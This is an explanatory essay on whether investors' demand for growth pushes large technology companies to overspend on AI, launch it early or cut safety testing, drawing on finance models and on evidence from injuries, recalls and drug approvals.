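# How pressure to keep growing shapes large technology companies' AI deployment and safety decisions

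## What is growth pressure, and which companies are under it?

Growth pressure is the incentive managers have to show new growth because investors have already priced that growth into the company's shares, and the managers' pay depends on the share price. It is strongest at mature incumbents, firms that dominate their main market and so have limited room to grow there. Five American technology companies fit this description to different degrees: Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Amazon and Apple. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, these companies have added AI to search engines, office software, phones and social networks, and most of them have spent heavily on data centres for it.

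Critics argue that the need to look like a growing company explains much of the speed at which large technology companies deploy AI. Defenders answer that customers want the technology and that any firm in the same position would move as fast. Evaluating these arguments requires some basic finance.

### Why a share price depends on growth

A share is a claim on the cash a company will produce for its owners in future. Investors pay less for cash that arrives later, and they require a yearly return that makes up for the risk. If cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever, adding up all the discounted future amounts gives a short formula:

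value = next year's cash flow / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will generate $10 billion in cash next year and its investors require a 9% annual return. If they expect that cash flow to grow 6% a year indefinitely, the company is worth $10 billion divided by 0.03 (9% minus 6%), or about $333 billion. If they come to expect 3% growth, it is worth $10 billion divided by 0.06, or about $167 billion, which is half as much even though next year's cash flow is the same. With no expected growth, it would be worth about $111 billion, so two-thirds of the original $333 billion came from expected growth.

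No real company grows at 6% forever, and analysts usually forecast the first several years separately before assuming a lower rate. But the formula shows how much managers might reasonably give up to keep growth going. Suppose the company has slowed to 3% and could return to 6% by investing heavily. If it gave up half of next year's cash flow and then grew at 6% from the remaining $5 billion, it would still be worth $167 billion. Any cheaper plan would leave shareholders better off, provided the growth arrives. The share price, though, moves as soon as investors believe in the growth, which may be years before anyone can check whether it has arrived.

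Four terms recur in this debate. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. The price-earnings multiple is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share, and it rises when investors expect more growth. Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its revenue, costs or spending.

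Profit and free cash flow can move in opposite directions during an investment boom. If a company buys $50 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over five years, its free cash flow falls by $50 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Alphabet's revenue of $119.8 billion beat analysts' expectations by 2.2%, and its earnings per share beat them by much more. According to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), the shares still dipped because free cash flow had turned negative and management had raised its capital spending guidance.

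### How the share price reaches managers

Pay is the most direct way growth pressure reaches executives. Meta's 2026 plan for its senior executives is an extreme case. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) describes options to buy shares at prices from $1,116 to $3,727. If the shares do not reach those prices within five years, the options expire worthless. At the top price, three of the executives would each hold options and stock units worth about $921 million. To reach that price, Meta's market value would have to rise from roughly $1.5 trillion to $9 trillion by 2031 (Fortune, 2026), or about 43% a year. The options have no operational conditions, whereas Tesla's comparable awards to Elon Musk did, and allowed ten years.

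The other routes are hiring and acquisitions, which the writer and activist Cory Doctorow describes in *Two weak spots in Big Tech economics* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic. Amazon then traded at 37.65 times earnings and the retailer Target at 13.34. If both want to hire the same engineer, Amazon can pay much of the offer in newly issued shares, while Target must pay mostly in cash it has earned from customers. Amazon has the same advantage when both bid for another company. The advantage reverses when growth stops, because the shares that staff were paid in lose value and staff start to leave just when the company needs them.

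Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, so it is cheap for the company only when investors price the shares above what the business will turn out to be worth. Doctorow therefore overstates the case when he likens it to a private money-printer. The retention problem arises whether or not the old share price was justified, because an employee whose unvested shares lose a quarter of their value has taken a pay cut.

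### Meta's fall in February 2022

Something close to this happened to Meta on 3 February 2022, when its shares fell 26%, from $323.00 to $237.76. CBS News (2022) put the loss of market value at about $237 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any listed company. The Los Angeles Times' *A plunge in Facebook’s parent company weighs on tech stocks* (2022) put it at more than $230 billion, and Michigan Public (2022) at more than $250 billion. The CBS figure best fits the market value of about $900 billion that Vanian (2022) reported for the company before the fall.

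The bad news in the previous quarter's results was modest by comparison. Meta earned $3.67 a share, where analysts had expected $3.85, and revenue was roughly in line. Facebook's daily users fell from 1.93 billion to 1.929 billion, the first decline in its history (The Next Web, 2022). But the outlook changed, with Meta forecasting revenue well below analysts' expectations after Apple's new privacy rules had made advertising harder and TikTok had taken some of its audience.

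The formula helps explain the size of the fall. For the example company above, lowering expected growth from 6% to 5% cuts the value by a quarter. Raising the required return from 9% to 10% does the same, and investors in early 2022 were also preparing for higher interest rates. Facebook's shares had a smaller fall in July 2018, when they dropped 19% on results that showed revenue up 42%. Salmon (2018), in *Facebook's fall marks decisive turn in tech*, called those results "objectively excellent" except that they fell short of what the company had promised.

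Besides growth, investors in 2022 were concerned about Meta's profit, which had fallen because the company was spending heavily on virtual reality and the "metaverse", the shared digital world that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had made its new direction. Vanian read the fall in Meta's share price as investors rejecting those plans. The episode suggests that investors punish a growth company for slowing, but may also punish it for spending heavily on a growth plan they do not believe in.

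Meta later responded partly as a mature company would. It announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, and reported buying back $27.93 billion of its own shares that year and authorising another $40 billion in buybacks. Returning cash to shareholders this way is the main alternative to looking for new growth.

### The five companies

In *Invisible asymptotes*, Wei describes how Amazon's financial planners used to look for the ceiling that Amazon's growth would hit if the company carried on as it was. Each of the five companies now has such a ceiling in its core business. The table's figure for Google comes from Doctorow. The others are commonly cited round numbers that vary with how one defines the market.

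| Company | Core business | Position | Why growth there is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Advertising on Google Search | About 90% of searches worldwide | Few internet users are left to win |
| Microsoft | Windows and Office | Windows runs on roughly 70% of personal computers | Most large employers already pay for both |
| Meta | Advertising on its social apps | More than 3 billion users a day | Most people it can reach have joined, and their time is finite |
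| Amazon | Online retail | Roughly two-fifths of US online sales | It already serves most US households |
| Apple | The iPhone | Over half of US smartphones, about a fifth of sales worldwide | Most buyers are replacing a phone they already own |

A company can keep increasing its revenue after its number of users stops growing. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, chief executive Sundar Pichai reported that annual revenue had passed $400 billion for the first time and that Search revenue had grown by 17% in the quarter. Even a company with nine-tenths of the search market can earn more from each search. Alphabet's younger cloud computing business, which rents out computing power, grew by 48% and had a backlog of $240 billion in contracted sales not yet delivered. Microsoft and Amazon also have large cloud businesses, so "mature" describes these companies' original markets better than it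 describes the companies.

Of the five companies, only Apple did not significantly expand its capex plans in the autumn of 2025. A year later, *Apple Is the Only Magnificent Seven Stock Near a Record* (Ehsan, 2026) found that Apple's share price had held up better than those of the other six Magnificent Seven companies, which include the other four discussed here. A comparison on one date is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that investors will pay a premium only for heavy AI spending.

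### Doctorow's argument and the replies to it

Doctorow has made the best-known case that growth pressure drives the AI boom. He begins with Google, which could not double its users once it had 90% of searches, though its share price still depended on rapid growth. In Pluralistic's *How much (little) are the AI companies making*, from June 2025, he argues that the big companies therefore promoted one new technology after another: the metaverse, cryptocurrency and then AI. In his account, each venture only has to look plausible until the next one comes along. He also argues that companies have added AI buttons to familiar products so they can tell Wall Street that people are "using AI".

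Doctorow has since said, in a speech quoted by Willison (2025), that investors are being told AI will replace workers, with employers and AI companies splitting the saved wages. In his 2026 book, he calls being a growth company "awfully nice" but "awfully precarious" (quoted in Kilian, 2026, *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*). In a Salon interview, *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he argues that executives have a rational motive for pursuing endless growth, because their wealth and their power to buy other companies depend on it. He thinks critics on the left are wrong to treat this pursuit as mere ideology.

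Doctorow's account of incentives is sound as far as it goes, but his predictions are weaker. He expects a company that stalls to lose most of its value and perhaps never recover, but Meta was worth far more in March 2026 than before its fall in 2022. His dismissal of AI as a product has held up even less well. In March 2025 he wrote that hardly anyone used it, which is no longer tenable. His argument about motive could still be right, since a company may promote a useful technology to support its share price. But if the technology is useful, the motive is much harder to detect, because a company under no pressure would also invest in it.

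The strongest reply accepts that there is a bubble. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* (November 2025), the analyst Ben Thompson draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculative manias fund infrastructure that cautious investors would not. Telecoms companies in the 1990s laid far more optical fibre than their customers could use, and many went bankrupt, but the fibre remained and made the later internet cheap. Thompson adds an argument from Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber that a boom also coordinates invention, because many firms develop complementary technologies at once. He concedes that AI chips have little lasting value, since they wear out or become obsolete within about five years. He sees more lasting value in chip factories and power supply, which could serve other uses for decades.

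This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but it has two gaps. The fibre became cheap because its owners failed, whereas profitable incumbents can absorb a loss and keep control of their assets. The argument also doesn't address safety, since a power station that outlasts the boom does not compensate people harmed by a badly tested product.

### Three claims and their rivals

Doctorow's argument runs together three claims that need different evidence, and each could be true without the others.

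The first is that growth pressure raises spending. Here, investment is "faster than warranted" if its expected return, given what managers knew at the time, was below the return investors require. A later crash would not by itself prove this, because a sensible investment can still lose money. Economists use the term "catering" for choosing a strategy because investors currently reward it, rather than because it creates the most long-run value.

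The second claim is that growth pressure leads companies to release products ahead of demand. Demand here means what users would choose and pay for if they could easily decline. That is hard to observe when companies bundle AI into a product people already buy, often while raising its price. High usage is weak evidence of demand if the feature is on by default and difficult to remove.

The third is that growth pressure weakens safety work. The fairest benchmark is safety readiness, which means that a company has tested for known serious risks and reduced them to its own stated standard before release. A company moves too fast if it releases a product before reaching that point, or lowers the standard to reach it. Even then, someone would have to show that pressure from investors caused the haste, since engineers also cut corners for other reasons.

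Four other explanations could account for the same behaviour:

- *Real demand.* Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in autumn 2025 that the company was earning money from new computing capacity as fast as it could install it. If so, spending should follow orders, and customers should pay for AI when it is sold separately. Jassy had an obvious interest in saying this.
- *Fear of losing the core business.* Microsoft fought the browser company Netscape in the 1990s because it saw a threat to what it already had. BusinessLIVE's *Shareholders find no fault with strategy as Facebook market value hits $1-trillion* (2021) describes Zuckerberg as similarly "paranoid about obsolescence". A company acting from this fear would hurry even if its shares carried no growth premium, and would hurry most where a rival could replace its main product. The overlap with growth pressure is considerable,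 since a threat to the core also lowers expected growth.
- *Founders' convictions.* Some people believe AI is the most important technology ever built and would pursue it at almost any share price. Zuckerberg is free to do so, because Meta's dual-class shares give him more votes than his share of ownership. Spending that continues through a steep fall in the shares would point this way.
- *A race that drives young companies too.* By November 2025 OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion on about $13 billion of reported revenue, Thompson noted, with no mature business to protect and no listed shares. If young companies spend and release as quickly as the incumbents, maturity is probably not the cause. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI also has to persuade investors that it will grow.

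## How can investors' demand for growth lead a sound company to a bad decision?

Investors can push a well-run company into a bad decision without anyone being foolish or dishonest. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) shows how, starting with the example of Amazon. In his letter to shareholders for 2001, founder Jeff Bezos described four years of "single-minded focus on growth", then almost two years spent nearly exclusively on lowering costs, and then a balance between the two. Wall Street analysts shifted their focus at about the same time. In February 1999, an analyst at Bear Stearns wrote that gross margins mattered in ordinary retail but not online, but by March 2001, an analyst at Lehman Brothers was warning that Amazon would have to raise them.

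Amazon may have been following its investors or leading them. In Aghion and Stein's model, a company does both at once, and as a result it pursues growth for too long.

### The choice between growth and margins

A manager has one unit of effort to divide between growth (selling more) and margins (earning more on each sale). A fraction e goes to growth and the rest to margins. The results depend on the manager's ability a, which nobody knows for certain, including the manager, and on the size of the remaining market, q:

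sales = a × e × q + luck

margins = a × (1 − e) + luck

Current profit, π, is the sum of the two. A larger market makes effort spent on growth more productive but doesn't change the productivity of effort spent on margins. A manager who cared only about profit would therefore put all their effort into growth when q is above 1 and into margins when q is below 1.

But the manager also cares about the current share price, P:

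U = π + αP

Here U is what the manager tries to maximise, and α is the fraction of their shares that they expect to sell before next period's profit arrives. A company could force α to zero by banning early sales, but Aghion and Stein explain that it might not, because locked-up shares do little to motivate a manager who may need money soon.

Investors see a company's sales and margins, but not how its manager divided effort between them. They set the share price by forecasting next period's profit, which depends on the manager's ability and on how much of this period's luck carries over. Investors learn more about that ability from a result the manager worked hard to achieve. A poor mark in French, for example, is weak evidence about the ability of a pupil who has been studying Spanish. So investors give more weight to sales when they think the company is pursuing growth, and more weight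 to margins when they think it is pursuing margins.

Suppose investors value a dollar of next period's profit at 90 cents today (δ = 0.9), half of any luck carries over (ρ = 0.5), and ability and both kinds of luck are equally uncertain (each has a variance of 1). At q = 1, investors who expect a growth strategy raise their profit forecast by 75 cents for each unexpected dollar from sales and by 50 cents for each unexpected dollar from margins. If they expect a margins strategy, the two amounts swap.

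If the market shrinks to q = 0.95, margins become the better choice. An average manager would earn, say, $95 million by pursuing growth or $100 million by pursuing margins. If investors expect growth, a manager who switches to margins adds $5 million to profit. But investors see no sales where they expected $95 million, and the unexpected $100 million from margins only partly reassures them, so they cut the company's value by about $20 million. With α at 0.5, the manager counts that as a $10 million loss. This outweighs the $5 million gain, so the manager stays with growth.

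The same comparison gives a cutoff for each strategy. Growth is self-fulfilling, meaning that a manager will pursue it if investors expect it, as long as

q ≥ 1 − αδ(βₛq − βₘ)

where βₛ and βₘ are the weights that investors expecting growth place on sales and margins. With the numbers above, βₛ is (q + 0.5)/(q² + 1) and βₘ is 0.5. Margins are self-fulfilling as long as

q ≤ 1 + αδ(0.75 − 0.5q)

Solving both as equalities gives the range of market sizes in which either strategy can last:

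| Weight on the share price (α) | Growth can last down to q = | Margins can last up to q = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.16 |

Investors in this model are fully rational and guess the company's strategy correctly, so the average share price is the same under either strategy. A company that stays with growth at q = 0.95 gives up 5% of its current profit without raising its average share price, because investors already expected it to stay with growth.

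Aghion and Stein argue that a manager could not escape this pressure just by announcing a change of strategy. Investors could not trust the announcement, because a manager who privately expected strong sales would claim to be pursuing growth in order to take credit for them. Hiring a known cost-cutter would be more convincing, but an outsider may know the business less well.

### Why the company changes course late and abruptly

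The more a company sells now, the fewer customers it has left to win later, so pursuing growth gradually reduces q. Aghion and Stein assume that investors keep last period's expectation as long as the company still has a reason to fulfil it. A growth company whose market is filling up should start moving effort into margins when q reaches 1. With α at 0.5, it keeps pursuing growth until q falls to 0.91. At that point, pursuing growth no longer benefits the company, whatever investors believe. Since investors know this too, the company stops pursuing growth altogether.

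In one of their simulations, which uses different numbers and a shrinking flow of new customers, the best policy shifts gradually from growth to margins between periods 14 and 30. The company that caters to investors pursues only growth until period 18, then abandons it completely. Unmet demand builds up again while the company neglects sales, so it returns to growth once before settling on margins.

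Less sophisticated investors make the trap harder to escape. In another simulation, rational investors can sustain either strategy at market sizes between 0.71 and 1.41. When investors look at only one measure at a time, the range widens to between 0.65 and 1.55, because a manager who switches to improving margins gets no credit for it. Aghion and Stein add that investors may value a whole category of companies by the same rule, as they may have done with internet retailers in the 1990s. One company with excellent prospects could then force the others to pursue growth too. If that is happening in AI, the fast-growing cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet put pressure on Meta, which has no comparable business.

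For AI, the model predicts that a company will push growth too far when its share price reacts strongly to growth figures and its managers can sell their shares soon. The level of the share price does not matter in itself. The model also predicts that such a company will cut back suddenly, if it does cut back. To test whether managers are catering to investors, Aghion and Stein propose comparing companies whose managers care a lot about the current share price with private companies, or with companies whose managers hold large stakes they cannot easily sell. If both kinds change strategy together, the likely cause is a change in business opportunities rather than catering. By this reasoning, a founder like Zuckerberg should cater less than a hired chief executive.

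The argument depends on investors not immediately seeing what the manager has chosen. If they could see it, they would stop treating low sales as a sign of low ability, and the penalty for switching would disappear. Large technology companies publish their capital spending every quarter and often forecast it, but outsiders rarely see how they divide their engineers, computing time and executives' attention. The argument should therefore apply less to data-centre budgets than to these internal decisions.

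### Safety as a third task

Safety work is among the hardest of these choices for investors to observe, and Aghion and Stein leave it out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a way to analyze it. The paper studies workers with several duties when their employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

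Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without incentive pay and will divide it as their employer asks. But if they can shift effort freely between a task that is measured and one that isn't, any bonus for the measured task leads them to stop doing the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer can measure the measured task well.

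Joining this argument to Aghion and Stein's gives an extension that neither paper contains. Let the manager divide effort among growth, margins and safety. Safety work adds nothing to current sales or margins, but it reduces next period's losses from accidents, lawsuits and withdrawn products. Investors cannot see it. Aghion and Stein could leave next period's profit, π₂, out of the manager's calculation because in their model the manager's choices did not affect it. Safety work does affect it, so the full expression returns:

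U = π + αP + (1 − α)δπ₂

Suppose q = 1, α = 0.5, the other numbers are as before, and investors expect growth. The manager can move enough effort from growth to safety to lose $1 of current sales. Long-term shareholders gain if this prevents more than $1 of later losses, in today's money. The manager loses the same $1, plus 34 cents from the fall in the share price (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75), and counts only half of the later benefit. The manager will therefore do the safety work only if it prevents at least $2.68 of later losses. If α is 0.2, the figure is $1.42. If α is 1, the manager won't do the work, however large the losses it would prevent.

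This example is simplified, and real managers have other reasons to care about safety. An accident may happen before they sell their shares, or it may cost them their jobs. Published tests and outside audits can also let investors see some of the safety work, which reduces the penalty for doing it. But the calculation includes only the company's own losses, so even the long-term shareholders in the example have too little reason to prevent harm to people who are never compensated.

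If the extension is right, growth pressure in AI will mainly reduce the safety work that outsiders cannot check, such as the time a team spends looking for unexpected failures before a launch. Work that produces a visible document, such as a model card, should be cut less. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend assigning hard-to-measure tasks to different people, whose pay depends less on measured results. A safety team with its own budget and no growth bonus would be one way to do this, provided the managers above it do not overrule it for the sake of their own bonuses.

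### Surplus cash and overpriced shares

Managers may also want growth for themselves, whatever investors think. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the financial economist Michael Jensen argued that managers of mature companies have reasons to expand them beyond their best size. A larger company gives managers more power and usually more pay, and creates senior posts to which they can promote staff. Competition normally limits the waste, but a company with a very profitable core business can afford poor investments for years.

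Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean what is more clearly called surplus cash, the cash left over after a company has funded every project expected to earn at least the return investors require. A company that spent its entire cash flow on unnecessary data centres would have no free cash flow in the accounting sense but a great deal in Jensen's.

His main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies generated $48.5 billion in cash. Demand for oil was falling, and the industry needed to shrink. Instead, the companies kept exploring, although estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, for example, and Exxon bought the office-equipment maker Vydec. Investors disliked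 the spending. Oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced larger exploration budgets between 1975 and 1981, whereas other industrial companies' shares rose when they announced more investment.

The share price reaction to spending announcements helps distinguish Jensen's argument, that managers waste surplus cash, from the growth-pressure argument. A company's shares should rise when it announces more AI spending if investors are demanding it. If managers are wasting cash, the shares should fall and the spending should continue anyway. Alphabet's shares dipped in 2026 when it raised its spending guidance, which fits Jensen's argument, though a single dip has many possible causes.

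The risk of waste depends largely on whether AI is a good investment. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, stresses that the problem requires both high cash flow and a shortage of good opportunities. A company with plenty of profitable projects has no surplus to waste, however much it spends. The comparison with oil is also imperfect because the five technology companies know far more about computing than Exxon knew about office equipment. It fits better if managers keep spending after they come to expect poor returns. Stulz reports Jensen's later estimate that General Motors spent $100 billion more on research and capital investment in the 1980s than it gained in value.

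Jensen's remedy was to make companies pay out their cash to shareholders, if necessary by borrowing the money and committing themselves to interest payments. Borrowing to build data centres does not have the same effect, because managers keep control of the money, but it does expose their plans to lenders. As capital spending uses up the cash from the core business and companies turn to outside finance, Jensen's theory predicts that they will face more scrutiny and have less room for waste.

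Jensen's later paper *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* considers companies whose shares are overvalued, for example priced at twice their underlying value or more. By definition, an overvalued company cannot perform well enough to justify its share price except by luck. The example company in the previous section would be overvalued if investors priced it for 6% growth while its managers privately knew they could achieve 3% at most.

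Admitting that the company can't justify its share price would bring the price down at once, and Jensen doubts that a board would accept that. He imagines the board replying that it will find a chief executive who can deliver the growth. So managers first use up their good projects and then turn to ones that only appear to justify the price. They pay for acquisitions with overpriced shares, or invest in whatever the market currently believes will create value. Some eventually falsify the accounts. Jensen (2004), in an earlier version of *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, warned that paying managers in shares makes this problem worse. His warning conflicts with the usual view that shares align managers with owners, which he had done much to spread.

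Jensen's most detailed case is the telecoms company Nortel. Between 1997 and 2001 it bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion, paying for many of them with its highly priced shares. It later wrote off most of these purchases and closed most of the businesses. Jensen calculated that Nortel's 1997 shareholders were $44.5 billion worse off by the end of 2001 than if they had earned a 12% yearly return. He also guessed that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion while trying to defend the $40 billion of excess valuation.

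Doctorow's account of the AI boom resembles this argument and has the same weakness, that outsiders cannot easily tell when shares are overpriced. Jensen's test is whether managers believe they can meet the market's expectations, and managers have strong reasons to keep their doubts private. If his theory applies to AI, companies' internal forecasts should be less optimistic than what they tell investors, and companies should favor projects that investors can see over less visible ones with better returns. If managers are as optimistic in private as in public, they may still be wrong about AI, but Jensen's theory would not explain their decisions.

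### Why established companies might move slowly

Economists have long had reason to expect dominant companies to be too slow with new technology. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who has no existing business to lose. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and an invention would raise this to $12 billion, the monopolist gains only $2 billion, while an outside inventor who could use it to take over the market would gain the full $12 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones.

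Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could bring the invention into its market. The result changes if a rival can too. Suppose the company's profit would fall to $3 billion if it didn't invest, because a rival would introduce the invention first. Investing is then worth $9 billion to the company, the difference between $12 billion and $3 billion. Arrow's argument was also about cheaper ways to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that for new products, a monopolist can have the stronger incentive, for example when the new product is better than the old one and the monopolist would sell both.

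The replacement effect implies that Google would hesitate to offer a chatbot that answers questions without showing search ads, then hurry once another company offered one. A sudden change of pace after ChatGPT's release would therefore be good evidence that Google feared for its core business, but weak evidence of growth pressure, because its share price already depended on growth before ChatGPT existed.

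In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the management scholar Clayton Christensen argued instead that good companies fail because they listen to their best customers. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one by those customers' standards, and it appeals to a small market with low profits. Managers who allocate money sensibly keep declining to invest in it until it is good enough to draw away their main customers, and by then newer companies are ahead.

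Christensen argues that the need for growth is one cause of delay. A company with $400 billion in yearly revenue, roughly Alphabet's size, must find $40 billion in new revenue to grow by 10%. That is about three times OpenAI's reported revenue in November 2025. A promising product that might earn $100 million makes no visible difference, so a large company under growth pressure may ignore it, but it will be very interested in anything that could plausibly earn tens of billions.

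Christensen's argument and the growth-pressure argument can therefore both be true at different times. Pressure to grow makes large companies neglect a technology while it is small, then rush once investors believe it will be enormous. A large company that invested in AI at the same pace before and after investors became excited about it would count against both arguments.

### Launching before testing is finished

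Competition can lead companies to skip testing even when the stock market plays no part. *I Don't "Recall"* (Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek, 2022) models two companies that are about to launch new products. Each can run quality tests, which remove any defects but delay the launch, or launch at once and risk a recall. A recall costs money and damages the product's reputation. In the model, competition may lead both companies to skip testing, even though both would earn more if they could commit to testing.

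In a simple example with invented numbers, two companies compete for $20 billion of profit. If they launch together, they split it equally. If one launches while the other is still testing, the early company gets $15 billion and the other gets $5 billion. Launching without testing brings an expected recall cost of $3 billion.

| | B tests | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns $10bn, B earns $10bn | A earns $5bn, B earns $12bn |
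| A launches early | A earns $12bn, B earns $5bn | A earns $7bn, B earns $7bn |

A and B each earn $2 billion more by launching early, whatever the other does. So both launch early and earn $7 billion, but they would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. In this example, testing would be the better choice if the expected recall cost exceeded $5 billion. Growth pressure would raise that threshold. If managers valued the share-price effect of an early launch at $2 billion, it would be $7 billion.

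Harsher penalties do not always make companies more careful, however. Kim and colleagues find that when a rival might go bankrupt, worse consequences from a recall can make companies more inclined to rush. One possible reason is that a recall could ruin the rival and leave its customers to whoever already has a product on sale. This matters for AI because Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a failure that would bankrupt a young company. A heavy fine might therefore make the young company more careful while encouraging its larger competitor to rush.

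Samsung's experience shows how attractive an early launch can look at first. *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (Toh, 2016) reports that Samsung had brought forward its main phone launches by about a month to get ahead of rivals, notably Apple's new iPhone. The strategy helped Samsung earn its best quarterly profit in more than two years, but the company then had to recall the Galaxy Note 7 two weeks after launch.

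AI products differ from phones in ways that affect when a company should launch. A developer can correct many faults with an update, which makes launching early cheaper and sometimes reasonable, since some problems appear only when many people use a product. But unlike testing in the game, testing an AI model cannot guarantee that it has no serious defects, so a company gets less protection for the time it gives up. An update also cannot undo harm the product has already done to someone. The game predicts that a company, young or mature, will rush most when being first brings lasting customers and it expects to lose little from failures.

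## Does investor pressure make companies in other industries rush products or cut safety?

Companies straining to meet a profit forecast injure more of their workers and recall more of their products than other companies. The evidence that investors make companies rush new products is weaker, and almost none of it concerns growth pressure. Most researchers have instead studied earnings pressure, the incentive to report as much profit as analysts have forecast for the current quarter or year.

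Earnings pressure can be intense. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. But this pressure often works against growth, because companies can quickly raise this quarter's profit by investing less in the future.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

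*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched US workplace injury records for 2002 to 2011 with the results and forecasts of the companies that owned the workplaces. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual sites, such as factories and distribution centres, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

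Researchers cannot observe pressure directly, so Caskey and Ozel looked for companies that had met their earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share. Some companies land in this range by luck, but others do so because their managers saw a small miss coming and found a way to avoid it.

At the median workplace in this group, 4.24 of every 100 workers had a recorded injury or illness in a year, compared with 3.69 at other companies. For an employer of 10,000 people, that difference amounts to 55 more cases a year. Caskey and Ozel estimate that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher in this group.

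Caskey and Ozel found signs that heavier workloads and lower spending both contributed to the injuries. A 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries at companies that just met or beat analysts' forecasts than at others. Injuries also rose when these companies made unusually large cuts to discretionary costs, which include training and supervision. But companies don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers could not show that safety budgets had fallen.

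Three conditions weakened the link. Among companies in the band, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions had a large presence, and 4.8% lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums. Companies that relied on government contracts also had lower rates, probably because agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records. In each case, someone outside management makes injuries harder for managers to ignore, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that people neglect work nobody measures.

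This evidence is all correlational. A company with unexpectedly many orders might run its factories harder, injure more people and meet its forecast without feeling any pressure. But many such companies would beat their forecasts comfortably, and companies that did so had fewer injuries. The band also includes companies that landed there by luck, which dilutes the comparison, so the effect of real pressure could be larger than 12%.

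Later research mostly agrees. According to UCLA Anderson Review, studies have found that injury rates are 10% higher when a company is targeted by short sellers, who profit if its share price falls. Safety also improves in the two years after private-equity firms take listed companies private, though this may be only because the new owners want a clean record before they sell. Another finding is that workplaces that head office can easily visit normally have fewer violations, but they have more when managers are under pressure to meet a forecast. Closer oversight may therefore help only if the people at head office are not themselves trying to meet a target.

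### Analysts as monitors

Analysts set the forecasts that create earnings pressure, but they also ask awkward questions. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) used the same official injury records and found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. Moving from the bottom quarter of companies by analyst coverage to the top quarter was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 16.4% of the average rate. The link held after they accounted for whether a company had met or just beaten its forecast.

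Careful companies might attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues also looked at companies that lost coverage because a brokerage had closed or merged. Injury rates at their workplaces ended up 33.2% higher than at similar workplaces elsewhere. This effect is surprisingly large, since a company usually loses only one analyst when a brokerage closes, so the exact figure deserves some doubt. It is still plausible that analyst coverage improves safety, because companies with more analysts were more likely to tie executives' pay to safety, and their managers discussed safety more often on earnings calls.

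Pollution shows the same two effects. UCLA Anderson Review reports that US companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when a profit forecast was within reach than in quarters when they missed or beat it by a wide margin. Yet Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* that toxic emissions rose after the number of analysts covering a company fell. Investors can evidently cause harm by focusing on a profit target and prevent it by watching companies closely. But US companies have to record injuries and toxic releases, and analysts who wanted to compare AI companies' safety would have much less information.

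### Faulty products and hurried approvals

Earnings pressure also affects customers. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that companies were more likely to recall products, and recalled them more often, if they appeared to have changed their operations to reach a profit target. The link was weaker where customers had more bargaining power. Chen and colleagues also found that lowering quality to meet a forecast damaged the company's later performance, which hurts shareholders too. As in the injury research, though, researchers have to infer which companies were under pressure to reach a target, and a badly run company might both miss its plans and make faulty goods.

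People also rush when they have no shareholders. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice the average for other months. In the US and Europe, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same disease in other months of the same year.

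Cohen and colleagues think the surge happens because regulators want to finish pending reviews before the holidays. Official targets do not explain it, because they are counted from the date of each application and so fall throughout the year. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the drugs approved that month had even more problems. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for a drug's US market size did not change the result. The US estimate is only borderline statistically significant, while the European one is more certain.

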